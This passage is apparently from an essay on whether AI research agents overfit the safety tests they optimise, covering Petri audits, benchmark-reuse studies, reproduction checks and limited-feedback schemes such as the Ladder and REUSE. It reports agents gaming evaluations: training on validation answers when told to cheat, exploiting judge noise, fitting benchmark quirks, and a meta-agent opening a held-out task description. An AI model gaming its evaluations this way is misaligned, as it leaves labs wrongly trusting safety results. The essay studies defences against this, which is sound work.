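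A model can also earn a good safety rating by refusing to help, producing nonsense or recognising that it is being tested. The researchers therefore rejected models that did any of these measurably more than the untrained model, as well as models that became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model reached 48.0%, more than twice the best accepted score, but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

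The agents' best methods still only narrowly passed the limit on unjustified refusals. On the refusal scale, where 1 means no unjustified refusals, the untrained smaller model averaged 1.011 and the limit was 1.024. The winner on that model averaged 1.047, which is above the limit. It passed because the researchers rejected a model only if its whole 95% confidence interval was above the limit, and the winner's interval began at 1.024. The winner on the larger model also averaged above its limit and passed for the same reason. When agents submit hundreds of models to a noisy check, the highest scorer that passes may well be one that should have failed.

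Once the agents were optimising for Petri scores, Petri could no longer serve as an independent test of their methods. The other checks didn't replace it, because the ratings for refusal and awareness of being tested came from the same conversations as the safety score. The program that checked for nonsense didn't rely on a judge, but it used the same conversations too. The tests of general ability were separate, but they don't measure safety, and the researchers had also used them to accept or reject every submission.

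Chen and colleagues report no safety results for these winners from a test the agents hadn't optimised for. They audited the models again to produce the final scores, which should have removed some of the luck, but a second audit of the same kind can't show whether the agents had learned to suit Petri's scenarios or what its judge scores highly. The successful held-out results from the smaller models don't settle this either, because they concern different methods and targets.

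The same problem affects the experiment closest to how a lab might use research agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

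This comparison probably overstates the agent's performance, since 65% is the best of more than 50 results on the audit it was optimising. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* notes that the result doesn't show the agent reproduced the whole safety process for a commercial model. The researchers also didn't test whether any of the study's gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could change the model again.

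An independent test needn't have taken much extra work. The researchers already had public benchmarks for the ten faults in their main experiments, and could have run harder versions of them on the final model and the released Opus 4.8. If the two models had still scored about the same, we would have much better evidence that the agent had made the final model safer, rather than just adapting it to Petri.

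## Do research agents usually overfit the tests they reuse?

Machine learning researchers have tuned thousands of models on the same few benchmarks for decades, although textbooks advise scoring a finished model once, on an untouched test. Several large studies found that the benchmarks remained useful, even though in the mathematical worst case this much reuse would have made them useless long ago. Recent experiments with AI agents mostly had similar results, at least when the test was large and a program could mark the answers exactly.

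### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. Every existing model they tested did worse on the new images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports drops of 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet.

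Overfitting doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. As Hardt and Recht point out, the newest models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, so overfitting should have made their accuracy drop the most. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the best models' accuracy dropped the least. The drop more likely happened because the new images differed slightly from the old ones.

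In the same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle divides each test into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public score after every submission, but the private score decides the winner. The difference between the two scores is therefore an estimate of overfitting.

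Some competitions received up to 35,000 submissions, yet the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. In most of the largest competitions, the two scores still differed by more than chance would easily explain, especially among the top 10% of submissions. Even a tiny difference was detectable because these tests had thousands of items, and often hundreds of thousands.

Five of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy had larger gaps. In the worst one, the public and private parts weren't comparable samples. In three others, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't attribute these gaps to overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the best entries in some of the competitions. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test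 that people will reuse.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, in groups of 30. From each group they picked the model with the best score on a validation set and the model with the best score on the test set, then compared their test scores. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a much smaller language task. On CIFAR-10 the two methods tied in 48% of groups, nearly always because both led to the same model. The ranking of different types of model hardly changed.

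This experiment is less relevant to agents than it looks because the settings were chosen at random, without using earlier results. The researchers say a search that learns from earlier scores could overfit more.

### Agents that searched for days

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that spent 72 hours on each of 30 Kaggle competitions and used their scores on a fixed set of hidden answers to decide which solutions to build on. The study measured success by how the final solution would have ranked among the human entrants on a separate test.

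Earlier agents had performed worse when they searched for longer, which researchers attributed to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced this decline by letting agents split the data and score themselves. These agents ranked at the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. With fixed, hidden answers and outside scoring, the agents rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th. Results changed little when the researchers chose the final solution by its score on answers the search had never used instead of the reused ones.

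They conclude that the earlier decline came from unreliable scoring. Some solutions had lucky data splits, and others had bugs that produced perfect scores. This is good evidence that agents can search for 72 hours without overfitting a well-run test, although they warn that overfitting may still appear when agents get more computing power.

However, a small average error can hide many bad decisions. In an experiment in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a forest-type classifier in each of 200 rounds. The simplest version of the system kept whichever change gained the most on a reused test. With 2,000 test items, the classifier actually improved by 7.04 points, and the test overstated this by only 0.43 points. But 75 of the roughly 390 changes the system accepted across 30 runs brought no real improvement.

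With 10,000 items, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, but 71 of about 426 accepted changes were still useless, though some of these may have had real effects too small to measure. This hardly matters if a lab only wants a better classifier, but a lab that wants to know which of its safety measures work would be wrong about one in every five or six it accepts.

### Why the damage stays small

There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. One is that models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found. Another is that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit, as Feldman and colleagues found.

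Hardt and Recht add that researchers usually publish a result only if it clearly beats the previous best, so most scores never influence anyone else. Agents may lack this protection. In the study by Chen and colleagues, every result, including failures, went to a shared forum.

Bertran and colleagues investigate another explanation, that successful strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a way of preparing the data. They credit the idea to Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, who imagined describing a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. If the expert can rebuild the model from a few words, the model can't depend much on the details of the test.

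### The prompt-compression experiment

A fresh agent can fill the role of that expert. Bertran and colleagues used three agents, all running on Claude Opus. An explorer trained models and saw a validation score for each one, sometimes over several hundred rounds. A compressor read the explorer's records and described its strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens. A reproducer, which was a fresh agent, then tried to rebuild the model using only this description and the training data.

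The researchers did this for eight datasets covering tabular data, images, text, image generation and predicting which replies people prefer. They tested the explorer's strategy at each point where it had set a new best score. At 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of these 41 points, and the total was the same at 64 tokens. The three misses were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the description left out too much detail.

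Some descriptions were ordinary English and others were barely readable shorthand. For one language model, the explorer made about 30 non-standard choices, and the reproducers still matched it using a 16-token description. An 8-token description left out details such as the batch size, and performance dropped sharply.

The explorers' scores on data they had never queried also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets, so there was little overfitting to explain. In a companion experiment, agents did about as well when they were told only whether each model had beaten the best so far.

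The 5% tolerance is generous, though. It is relative to the explorer's score, so if the explorer reaches 94%, anything above about 89.5% counts as a match. On a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, the best models reached about 94%, and a reproducer with a blank prompt scored 91.1%, so it would have passed without any description. It would also have passed on a census task, where the best models reached about 82% and the blank prompt gave 79.2%.

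The gene-expression task is more informative. The blank prompt scored about 62% and the best models reached about 75%, so the description must have contained useful information. The reproducers' scores also usually matched the explorer's or fell slightly below it, which was better than the tolerance required.

### What happened when agents overfitted on purpose

If short descriptions work because the strategies are sound, they should fail when a strategy depends on the particular test items. Bertran and colleagues checked this by encouraging agents to cheat, giving the explorers the validation examples with answers and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which makes memorising more rewarding.

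The agents soon trained their models on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unused data. The researchers then gave fresh agents descriptions of up to 128 tokens and counted a reproduction as failed if it scored more than 5% below the explorer.

| Explorer's model | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
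| Validation gap above 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Validation gap of 10% or less | 6 | 58 |

Reproduction therefore caught every case of serious overfitting, with six false alarms. It works because the fresh agent can't act on knowledge of particular items. Even if a description includes an instruction to also train on the validation examples, the fresh agent doesn't have them, so it can reproduce an advantage that came from a better learning rate but not one that came from those examples.

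This makes reproduction a practical check for a lab that can't easily write new test items. The lab needs only a fresh agent, another training run and one more use of the existing test. It must also hide the result from the explorer, or the check becomes another source of feedback.

But the agents in this experiment cheated in the most obvious way, by training on the test. This contamination produces large gaps. Fitting a test through scores alone would usually produce smaller ones, which a check with a 5% tolerance could miss. Bertran and colleagues say they didn't try to model every subtle form of overuse.

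False alarms would also matter more in ordinary research, where serious overfitting is rarer. If 5 of every 100 checkpoints were seriously overfit, and the check performed as well as it did here, it would flag those 5 and about 9 that weren't seriously overfit. A failed reproduction is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

The exploits that Wen and colleagues found show what the check could and couldn't detect. An agent that kept its luckiest random seed would probably fail the check, because the fresh agent writes its own code and the same seed would produce a different model. An agent that had worked out individual test answers would fail too. But one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and a fresh agent could repeat that trick perfectly from a one-sentence description. In this respect, reproduction detects much the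 same problems as fresh items from the same source.

### Do these results apply to safety tests?

The most obvious difference is test size. The smallest classification test in the main compression experiment had 5,000 items, while the safety benchmarks that Chen and colleagues' agents optimised averaged about 200. Scores on a test 25 times smaller vary five times as much by chance.

The clearest signs that agents overfit come from small tests, such as Hu and Tang's 16-item test and the 30 maths problems that Ding and colleagues reused. If the 0.43-point overstatement in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* grew in inverse proportion to the square root of the test size, it would be about 1.4 points at 200 items, which is noticeable but far less than the worst-case bounds allow.

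A test can also have fewer independent items than its size suggests, as in the Kaggle competition with 4,000 recordings of seven people. Suppose a lab writes ten scenarios and makes 20 versions of each. If the results for two versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 items give only about as much information as 30 independent ones.

Bertran and colleagues used a 200-image validation set in their stress test, but those agents could see the images and answers, so we can learn little from it about what an agent would do if it saw only scores. An obvious next experiment would repeat their main study with 200 hidden items.

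Reproduction is less reliable on a small test too. Suppose the explorer's model gives 141 honest replies out of 200, so the tolerance is 7 replies. If the fresh agent's model is equally honest overall but the two models differ on 40 items, the fresh one will miss the target about 13% of the time by chance. A longer test or several fresh agents would help.

The experiment also used familiar problems. The reproducer needed only a few tokens because both agents knew the standard recipes for training an image classifier. There may be no standard recipe for training an honest model, and the explorer's main contribution may be thousands of carefully written conversations. A fresh agent with a one-line summary would have to write its own conversations, and could fail even if the original method was sound.

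The reassuring studies also mostly used answers that a program could check, while many safety tests rely on an AI judge. Averaging several judgments can reduce the noise that Arcadia Impact's agents exploited, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a judge rates any reply that sounds apologetic as more honest, a model that learns to apologise will score well on fresh items and in every reproduction.

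Small measurement errors matter more when failures are rare. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a classifier that is 90% accurate, but if a model does something dangerous in 1% of situations, one point is its entire failure rate. That model has about a 13% chance of passing all 200 items. If an agent submits ten equally dangerous models and their results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. With 5,000 items, each model would fail about 50 times, so none would get a perfect score.

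For the same reason, it isn't enough for a reused test to keep ranking models correctly. A company choosing between two image classifiers mainly wants to know which is better, but a lab deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it lies, because even the better of two models may lie too often.

Kaggle entrants and AI labs also have different incentives. Kaggle entrants see the public score during the competition but win on the private one, so they have a good reason not to overfit. A lab under pressure to release a model may have no private score to face. Suppose the lab requires 90% honesty on 200 items and its model's true rate is 85%. The model has about a 3% chance of passing. If the lab retrains it 20 times without improving it, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes rises to about 40%. The chance would be lower if the versions were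 similar, but the lab can stop as soon as one passes.

The agents in the main compression experiment were under no such pressure, since they were told to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. The stress test added both pressure and direct access to the answers, so it can't isolate the effect of pressure.

### A short strategy can suit only one kind of test

Even if none of these differences mattered, the compression experiment would not show whether a higher test score reflects broader honesty. The best idea from the agent with the 200-item deception test fits in ten words: "add conversations in which an employer asks for a cover-up". A fresh agent could follow it and get about the same score, but its model might still flatter customers as dishonestly as before.

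Bertran and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of failure, because they split one pool of data into validation and holdout sets. Their results help explain why agents don't usually fit the particular items in a test, but they don't rule out agents fitting the kind of item a test contains, which an agent can describe in very few words.

Other work suggests that agents find such strategies. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, language models searching for better programs produced some that suited a benchmark's fixed configurations, although nobody had prompted them to cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in KernelBench, a benchmark for small graphics-processor programs called kernels. KernelBench times each kernel on one fixed input, so an agent can score well with a kernel that is fast on that input but slow or broken on others.

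Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark experiment on prompt injection is the closest safety example. Its best method worked on some benchmarks but made the model worse on another, and a fresh agent would probably have reproduced both results.

Compression could still help a lab notice the problem, because it turns hundreds of experiments into something a person can read. Someone who knows what the test leaves out might quickly see that a recipe addresses cover-ups but not flattery. The lab should therefore ask for plain English, even if shorthand would save a few tokens.

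## How little feedback can agents work with?

When Wen and colleagues limited the number of scored submissions, the exploits stopped only at a limit of around 10. A lab can instead let an agent submit often and return less information each time. The counting argument's guarantee depends on how many different sequences of answers the agent could receive, so a rule that makes most answers uninformative can protect a test through hundreds of queries.

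### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed such a rule, the Ladder, for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The organiser chooses a step size in advance, for example 5 percentage points. Each submission then goes through three steps:

1. The organiser's program scores the submission on the hidden test.
2. If the score beats the best released score by more than one step, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and releases it as the new best.
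3. Otherwise, the program repeats the old best score.

On the 200-item deception test from earlier, a step of 5 points is 10 items. The untrained model and the agent's three recipes scored 120, 128, 127 and 141. The Ladder would return 120, 120, 120 and 140. The agent would still learn that the cover-up conversations helped a lot, but it would not see the rise of 8 items or the fall of 1, either of which could easily be luck.

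The scores the Ladder reports can only rise, and if they are rounded to the nearest 5 points, they can take only 21 values. Over 200 queries, that allows about 10^28 sequences of scores, compared with 10^800 for exact scores on a 10,000-item test. This lowers the upper bound on the error from 30 points to about 6, plus up to 2.5 for rounding.

Blum and Hardt prove that the worst-case error of the Ladder is of order (log k / n)^(1/3) for k queries and n items. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 raises this error by only about a quarter, whereas it can multiply the inflation from the majority-vote attack by ten. But halving the error takes eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for a single model fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt also show that no leaderboard can achieve an error below the order of √(log k / n). This bound is lower than the Ladder's error, so a better rule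 may exist.

The Ladder guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate, so Hardt and Ullman's proof that efficient methods eventually fail doesn't apply to it. Their proof concerns methods that must answer every query accurately.

A good step size is hard to choose before anyone has submitted anything, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the size automatically. It compares each new submission with the current best, item by item, and releases a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. A submission no better than the current best would pass this lenient test about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call the test mainly heuristic because it ignores how many tests have been run and how earlier answers shaped the submission.

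The defence still worked well in a simulation of the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, even against a stronger version that combined only the submissions that had set a new best. The final score was no further from the truth than the luckiest random submission's score would have been. Each new best makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker gets few useful answers.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten, two entries swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. But the competitors had seen Kaggle's detailed scores while building those entries. The replay shows that the Ladder can rank finished work, but not whether people or agents could do equally good work with so little feedback.

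### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues tested this with live agents and an even stricter rule. After each submission, the agent learned only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. The evaluator stopped answering after a fixed number of queries or improvements.

Agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat agents given full scores on all eight datasets, when both were tested on data that neither could query. The researchers ran each condition three times per dataset. They suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

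One-bit feedback also gives a much better guarantee than the 2^k possible sequences of k answers would suggest, because improvements are rare. The first model always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. If the agent has T queries, the history up to its j-th improvement is one of

N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

possibilities, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With at most 50 queries and 7 improvements, the seventh improvement can have C(49, 6), or about 14 million, different histories. If the agent could receive any sequence of answers to its last 49 queries, there would be 2^49, or about 560 trillion.

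To cover all seven improvements at once with 95% confidence, the researchers divide the 5% risk equally among them. The limit on the error at the j-th improvement is then

√( ln(2N × 7 / 0.05) / (2n) )

At the seventh improvement on a 5,000-item test, the logarithm is about 22.1, so the limit is √(22.1 / 10,000), or 4.7 points. The table also gives the limits for a 200-item test.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Limit with 5,000 items | Limit with 200 items |
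|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 19.7 points |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 23.5 points |

The lab must fix both caps before the run. If it picks them afterwards to suit what happened, the guarantee no longer holds.

On the five classification tasks, scores on the reused and unused data differed by 0 to 1.9 points, well inside the limits.

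### What a 200-item test can't certify

With 200 items, the ranges are too wide to certify most improvements. Suppose the agent's first model is honest on 60% of the items. For the lab to be sure that the seventh model is better than the first, their ranges mustn't overlap, so the seventh would have to score above 95%. With about 2,500 items, a rise from 60% to 70% would be enough.

The limits are tighter when scores are close to 0% or 100%, because they vary less by chance. Bertran and colleagues use a sharper formula for this case. For a model with 94% accuracy on 5,000 images, it narrows the range from 4.7 points either side of the score to 2.5 points below and 2.0 points above.

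The sharper formula helps with safety tests, where a good model should pass nearly every item, but a small test still gives a weak bound. If the seventh improvement were honest on all 200 items, the formula would show only that it lies in less than about 10.5% of the situations the test samples from. The bound would be about 1.8% for a single model, fixed in advance, that was honest on all 200 items, and about 0.4% for a seventh improvement that was honest on all 5,000 items of a larger test.

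One-bit feedback also counts any improvement, even by one item, which is a weakness the original Ladder avoids. Suppose a new model is exactly as honest as the current best and the two differ on 40 of the 200 items. The new model has about a 44% chance of a higher score, so the agent would often hear that a useless change had worked. If the lab required a margin of more than 10 items, the chance would fall to about 4%. The cap of seven improvements gives some protection, because each lucky "yes" counts toward it. But an agent that re-runs in the hope of a lucky result could use up all seven without making the model any safer.

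### Charging for every possible history

A lab may care less about the exact score than about whether each change it keeps is a real improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes a method called REUSE for this purpose. In each round, an agent submits up to K modified versions of the current system. The evaluator either promotes one to be the new current system or rejects them all. The agent learns only that decision.

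The evaluator compares each candidate with the current system on the same items and ignores those where both get the same result. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of the remaining items on average. The evaluator therefore calculates the probability of winning at least as many items by fair coin flips, and promotes the candidate only if that probability is tiny.

The guarantee depends on how tiny. REUSE starts with an overall error budget α, usually 5%, which is the accepted risk of even one false promotion in the entire run. At round t, after p promotions, each comparison gets this share of the budget:

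δ = α × w × v / ( C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1) )

Here w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). These weights spread the budget over all possible rounds and numbers of promotions, and each set of weights adds up to 1 however long the run lasts. The denominator divides what remains among all the comparisons that could have occurred at that point, including those in histories that didn't happen.

For example, suppose the agent submits eight candidates per round and has reached round 10 with two promotions. Those promotions could have occurred in any two of the nine earlier rounds, which gives 36 possible pairs of rounds. Each promotion could have gone to any of eight candidates, which gives 64 possibilities for each pair. That makes 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories. Each history allows eight new candidates, so there are 18,432 possible comparisons. The weights are 1/110 and 1/12, so this group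 of comparisons gets 0.05 / 1,320, or about 0.00004, and each comparison gets about two billionths.

REUSE uses half of each share for the promotion test and half to estimate the size of the improvement. The next table shows the evidence REUSE would require on a 200-item test if the candidate and the current system got different results on 40 items.

| Rule | Share of the error budget | Wins needed out of 40 | Rise in score needed |
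|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | 0.05 | 26 | 6 points |
| REUSE, first round, eight candidates | 0.0016 | 31 | 11 points |
| REUSE, fourth round, two promotions, one candidate | 0.00007 | 33 | 13 points |
| REUSE, tenth round, two promotions, eight candidates | 0.000000002 | 38 | 18 points |

The agent can make the test much easier to pass by using other data to choose its best candidate and submitting only that one, so that K is 1. Enlarging the test to 10,000 items would also lower the requirement from 13 points to about 2, if the two systems still differed on a fifth of the items.

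### How REUSE performed

The researchers tested REUSE against the simple rule of keeping whichever change gains the most. They used the forest-type experiment described earlier, a tabular classification task with 200 rounds per run, and measured real improvement on 50,000 examples that no method could access. These are the totals for all 30 runs with a 2,000-item test, and the average gain per run.

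| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the candidate with the largest gain | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | 193 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE eliminated the false promotions with almost no loss in average gain. With 10,000 items, it again made no false promotions and matched the simplest rule's gain of 7.19 points.

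However, an ordinary test at the 5% level already prevented nearly all the false promotions in the experiment, and dividing the 5% equally prevented all of them. Most of the benefit seems to come from requiring any statistical evidence at all, so the experiment doesn't show that a lab needs to account for every possible history. The extra protection in REUSE would matter more against an agent better at exploiting the decisions, and the researchers prove that such an agent can defeat a broad class of looser rules.

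A few runs are also a large part of why the gains were equal. Four of the 30 REUSE runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run under the other rules gained more than 7.5. The other 26 REUSE runs averaged about 6.5 points. The REUSE agent also searched differently. It kept a working draft of its program and didn't retry configurations it had already tested, so the feedback rule may not explain all of the difference.

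More importantly, the agent could see its full scores on a separate development set of 20,000 examples, as well as the promotion decisions. It submitted a candidate to the protected test only after a clear improvement on the development set. In ten further runs with the same settings, it used the protected test only about four times per run. A variant that queried the protected test in every round made an average of one promotion per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000, and still made no false promotions.

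A safety team could copy this arrangement by letting agents work freely on public benchmarks and reserving the sealed diagnostic for candidates that already look good. The protected test still helped when the development data were poor. With only 500 development examples and a lower threshold for submission, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no real improvement. When the researchers removed the protected test but told the agent it was still there, the system made six false promotions in ten runs. But the open and protected data in this experiment came from the same source. If public benchmarks measure a different kind of honesty from the sealed test, few good candidates may reach it.

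REUSE can also certify how much the system has improved over the whole run, but a small test can leave a lab unable to prove most of that improvement, even when feedback is tightly restricted. With 2,000 items, the average real gain was 7.02 points, but the lab could have guaranteed only 3.1 of them by comparing the final system directly with the original. With 10,000 items, it could have guaranteed 5.3 of 7.19 points.

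### Noisy answers

Dwork and colleagues took another approach with the reusable holdout, which adds random noise to some answers and withholds others. Their main method, Thresholdout, needs two samples from the same source. The analyst can study the training sample freely but can query the holdout sample only through a program.

For each query, the program compares the results on the two samples. If they differ by no more than a threshold of, say, 4 points, the program returns the training result, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the analyst can't learn much from exactly where the answers change. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

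For example, if a model is honest on 80% of the open items and 79% of the sealed ones, the answer is 80%. If another is honest on 90% of the open items and 81% of the sealed ones, the answer is roughly 81%, and the agent learns that it has overfitted. An agent whose methods usually generalise can therefore continue almost indefinitely. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of items, as long as the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of the number of items. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes this limit on bad hypotheses and proposes a related method for confirming findings before publication.

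Dwork and colleagues demonstrated Thresholdout on random data, where no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the answer in both samples, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared to be 63% accurate on an ordinary holdout of 10,000 examples, but the accuracy reported through Thresholdout stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the 10,000 variables carried information, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

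These experiments used less noise than the proof requires. As stated, the theorem requires a test of about 15 million items for 200 queries, a budget of 10 and answers accurate to within 10 points. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, so a lab would rely on the method's practical record instead of its guarantee.

Their other method, SparseValidate, is easier to use with a test of ordinary size. The analyst asks yes/no questions, such as whether a model's holdout score is much lower than its training score, and the program stops after a fixed number of yes answers. With 200 questions and at most five yes answers, there are about 2.6 billion possible sequences of answers, and the ceiling on the error for a 10,000-item test is 3.6 points. Without the limit on yes answers, the ceiling would be 8 points. For a 200-item test with the same limits,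 it is 25 points.

Thresholdout also suits a sealed diagnostic poorly because it gives the agent an open sample of the same kind. The agent would know what sort of deception the test measures and could train the model on that sort alone. The open and sealed scores would then rise together, and the program would report no problem.

### Sealed audits

Several proposals from 2026 put the hidden test inside the agent's improvement loop and call it a sealed audit. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) give an agent a reward after every update equal to the change in its score on a fixed hidden test, so the reward is negative when the score falls. "Goodhart-resistant" means the agent can't keep collecting reward without really improving.

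In the deception example, the rewards for going from 120 to 128, then to 127, then to 141 would be +8, −1 and +14. They add up to 21, the total rise from 120 to 141. The intermediate scores cancel over any number of steps, so the total reward depends only on the first and last scores. It can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest error in the test score of any model the agent could reach. If no score could be off by more than 5 points, the rewards could overstate the agent's progress by at most 10.

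The negative rewards are essential. Without them, an agent could alternate forever between the models that scored 127 and 128 and earn a point every second step. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, rewards for improvements alone added up to 1.42, while the true change was slightly negative.

However, the proof does not solve the hard problem, because it assumes that Δ is small. If the agent can use its rewards to find models that suit the test items, Δ may be large and the guarantee is useless. Each reward reveals the change in the score, so the agent gets as much information as if it saw the scores themselves. For 200 exact scores on a 200-item test, the counting argument puts no useful limit on Δ.

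Mittal and Gupta demonstrate this weakness themselves. On grid puzzles, an attacker made 8,000 queries to a 200-item test and saw only the scores. The apparent improvement exceeded the real one by 3.24 units of prediction error, about twice the 1.64 that 2Δ would allow for an ordinary set of models. The excess fell to zero when they used the Ladder, rounded the scores or released a score only once. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs on tests of up to 800 items and in none on tests of 3,200 or more.

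They describe their result as a condition for good measurement and state explicitly that it is not a safety guarantee, since the hidden test may not cover everything that matters. Their scoring rule stops an agent from earning rewards for progress it later undoes, but a lab would still need something like the Ladder to keep the test reliable.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a stricter audit called SEAL. The agent writes its own tests while it works, but a separate program decides whether to accept each update by comparing it with the current version on hidden cases. The agent sees neither the cases nor the scores. But if it can tell which version the system kept, it gets one bit of information per round, and REUSE explicitly accounts for that bit.

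Labs can also overuse a test by starting again whenever they dislike the result. To address this, *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) requires a research team to register its methods, its rule for choosing the final result and its statistical analysis before the run. The evaluator reveals the final scores only after the team has fixed its choice. Every audit the team starts uses up part of an error budget set in advance, even if the team abandons the audit halfway. If a lab divided a 5% budget equally among ten audits, each would have to meet a 0.5% standard, and quietly dropping the failures wouldn't loosen that standard.

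### Other channels and the cost of silence

All of these guarantees assume that the agent learns about the test items only through the permitted answers, so they no longer hold if, for example, it can also read the evaluator's logs. The model may also have seen the test during its original training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. They accept that only newly collected data would settle the question.

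The restrictions also make it harder to find out why a model failed. A "no" could mean that a recipe did nothing, that it reduced one kind of lie and increased another, or that a bug ruined the training run. In the study by He and colleagues, detailed failure reports led an agent to write training examples for a neglected skill. The agent couldn't have learned from one-bit feedback which skill to work on.

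This matters less in ordinary machine learning, where an agent can try something else and a failure wastes only computing time. If a sealed diagnostic shows that a model hides its mistakes from its supervisors, the lab needs to read the conversations in which it did so. The lab may also need to warn other teams or check models that it has already released. A rule that prevented this would protect the test but hinder the safety work that the test is supposed to support.

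A lab could prepare for this by randomly setting aside some items for diagnosis before the first run. If it set aside 50 of 200 items, people could read every failure among those 50 and pass on what they learned, while the other 150 stayed sealed. For a single model fixed in advance, the ceiling on the error would rise only from 9.6 to 11.1 points. But once the agent acts on what people found in the 50 items, it knows what kind of test it faces, so the lab can use the remaining 150 only to check whether the repair works in more situations of that kind.

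## What should agents be barred from reading or remembering?

Besides limiting feedback, a lab has to control what agents can read, what they can remember, and what they can learn from people who know the results. Researchers already use many such restrictions, though mainly on ordinary machine learning and business tasks. No published experiment seems to have measured how much a sealed safety diagnostic leaks with and without one of these restrictions on research agents.

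### Files, results and logs

Keeping test data under a separate computer account stops an agent from opening it, deliberately or by accident. Chen and colleagues protected their held-out benchmarks this way. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) shows what can happen without such a barrier. Agents adjusted the training of small models while it was under way, and a "meta-agent" rewrote the notes and code that later agents would start with. The researchers had set some tasks aside to test whether the notes helped on unfamiliar problems. Early on, the meta-agents could read other folders on the machine, and one opened the description of a held-out task. After the researchers hid those folders, agents that looked for them found only their own files or an empty directory.

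The audit covered only 20 meta-agent sessions, and the held-out task was image classification, not safety. But Lu and colleagues describe the read as accidental, so the agent's good intentions wouldn't have prevented it.

A lab should also check that the barrier works. Before each run, *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of software tasks for computer-using agents, tests whether the agent's own account can reach the protected files. If an isolation check fails, the run is discarded instead of given a lower score. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), agents can query the development questions freely, but the evaluator scores the test questions only if the request includes a secret key that the agents don't have.

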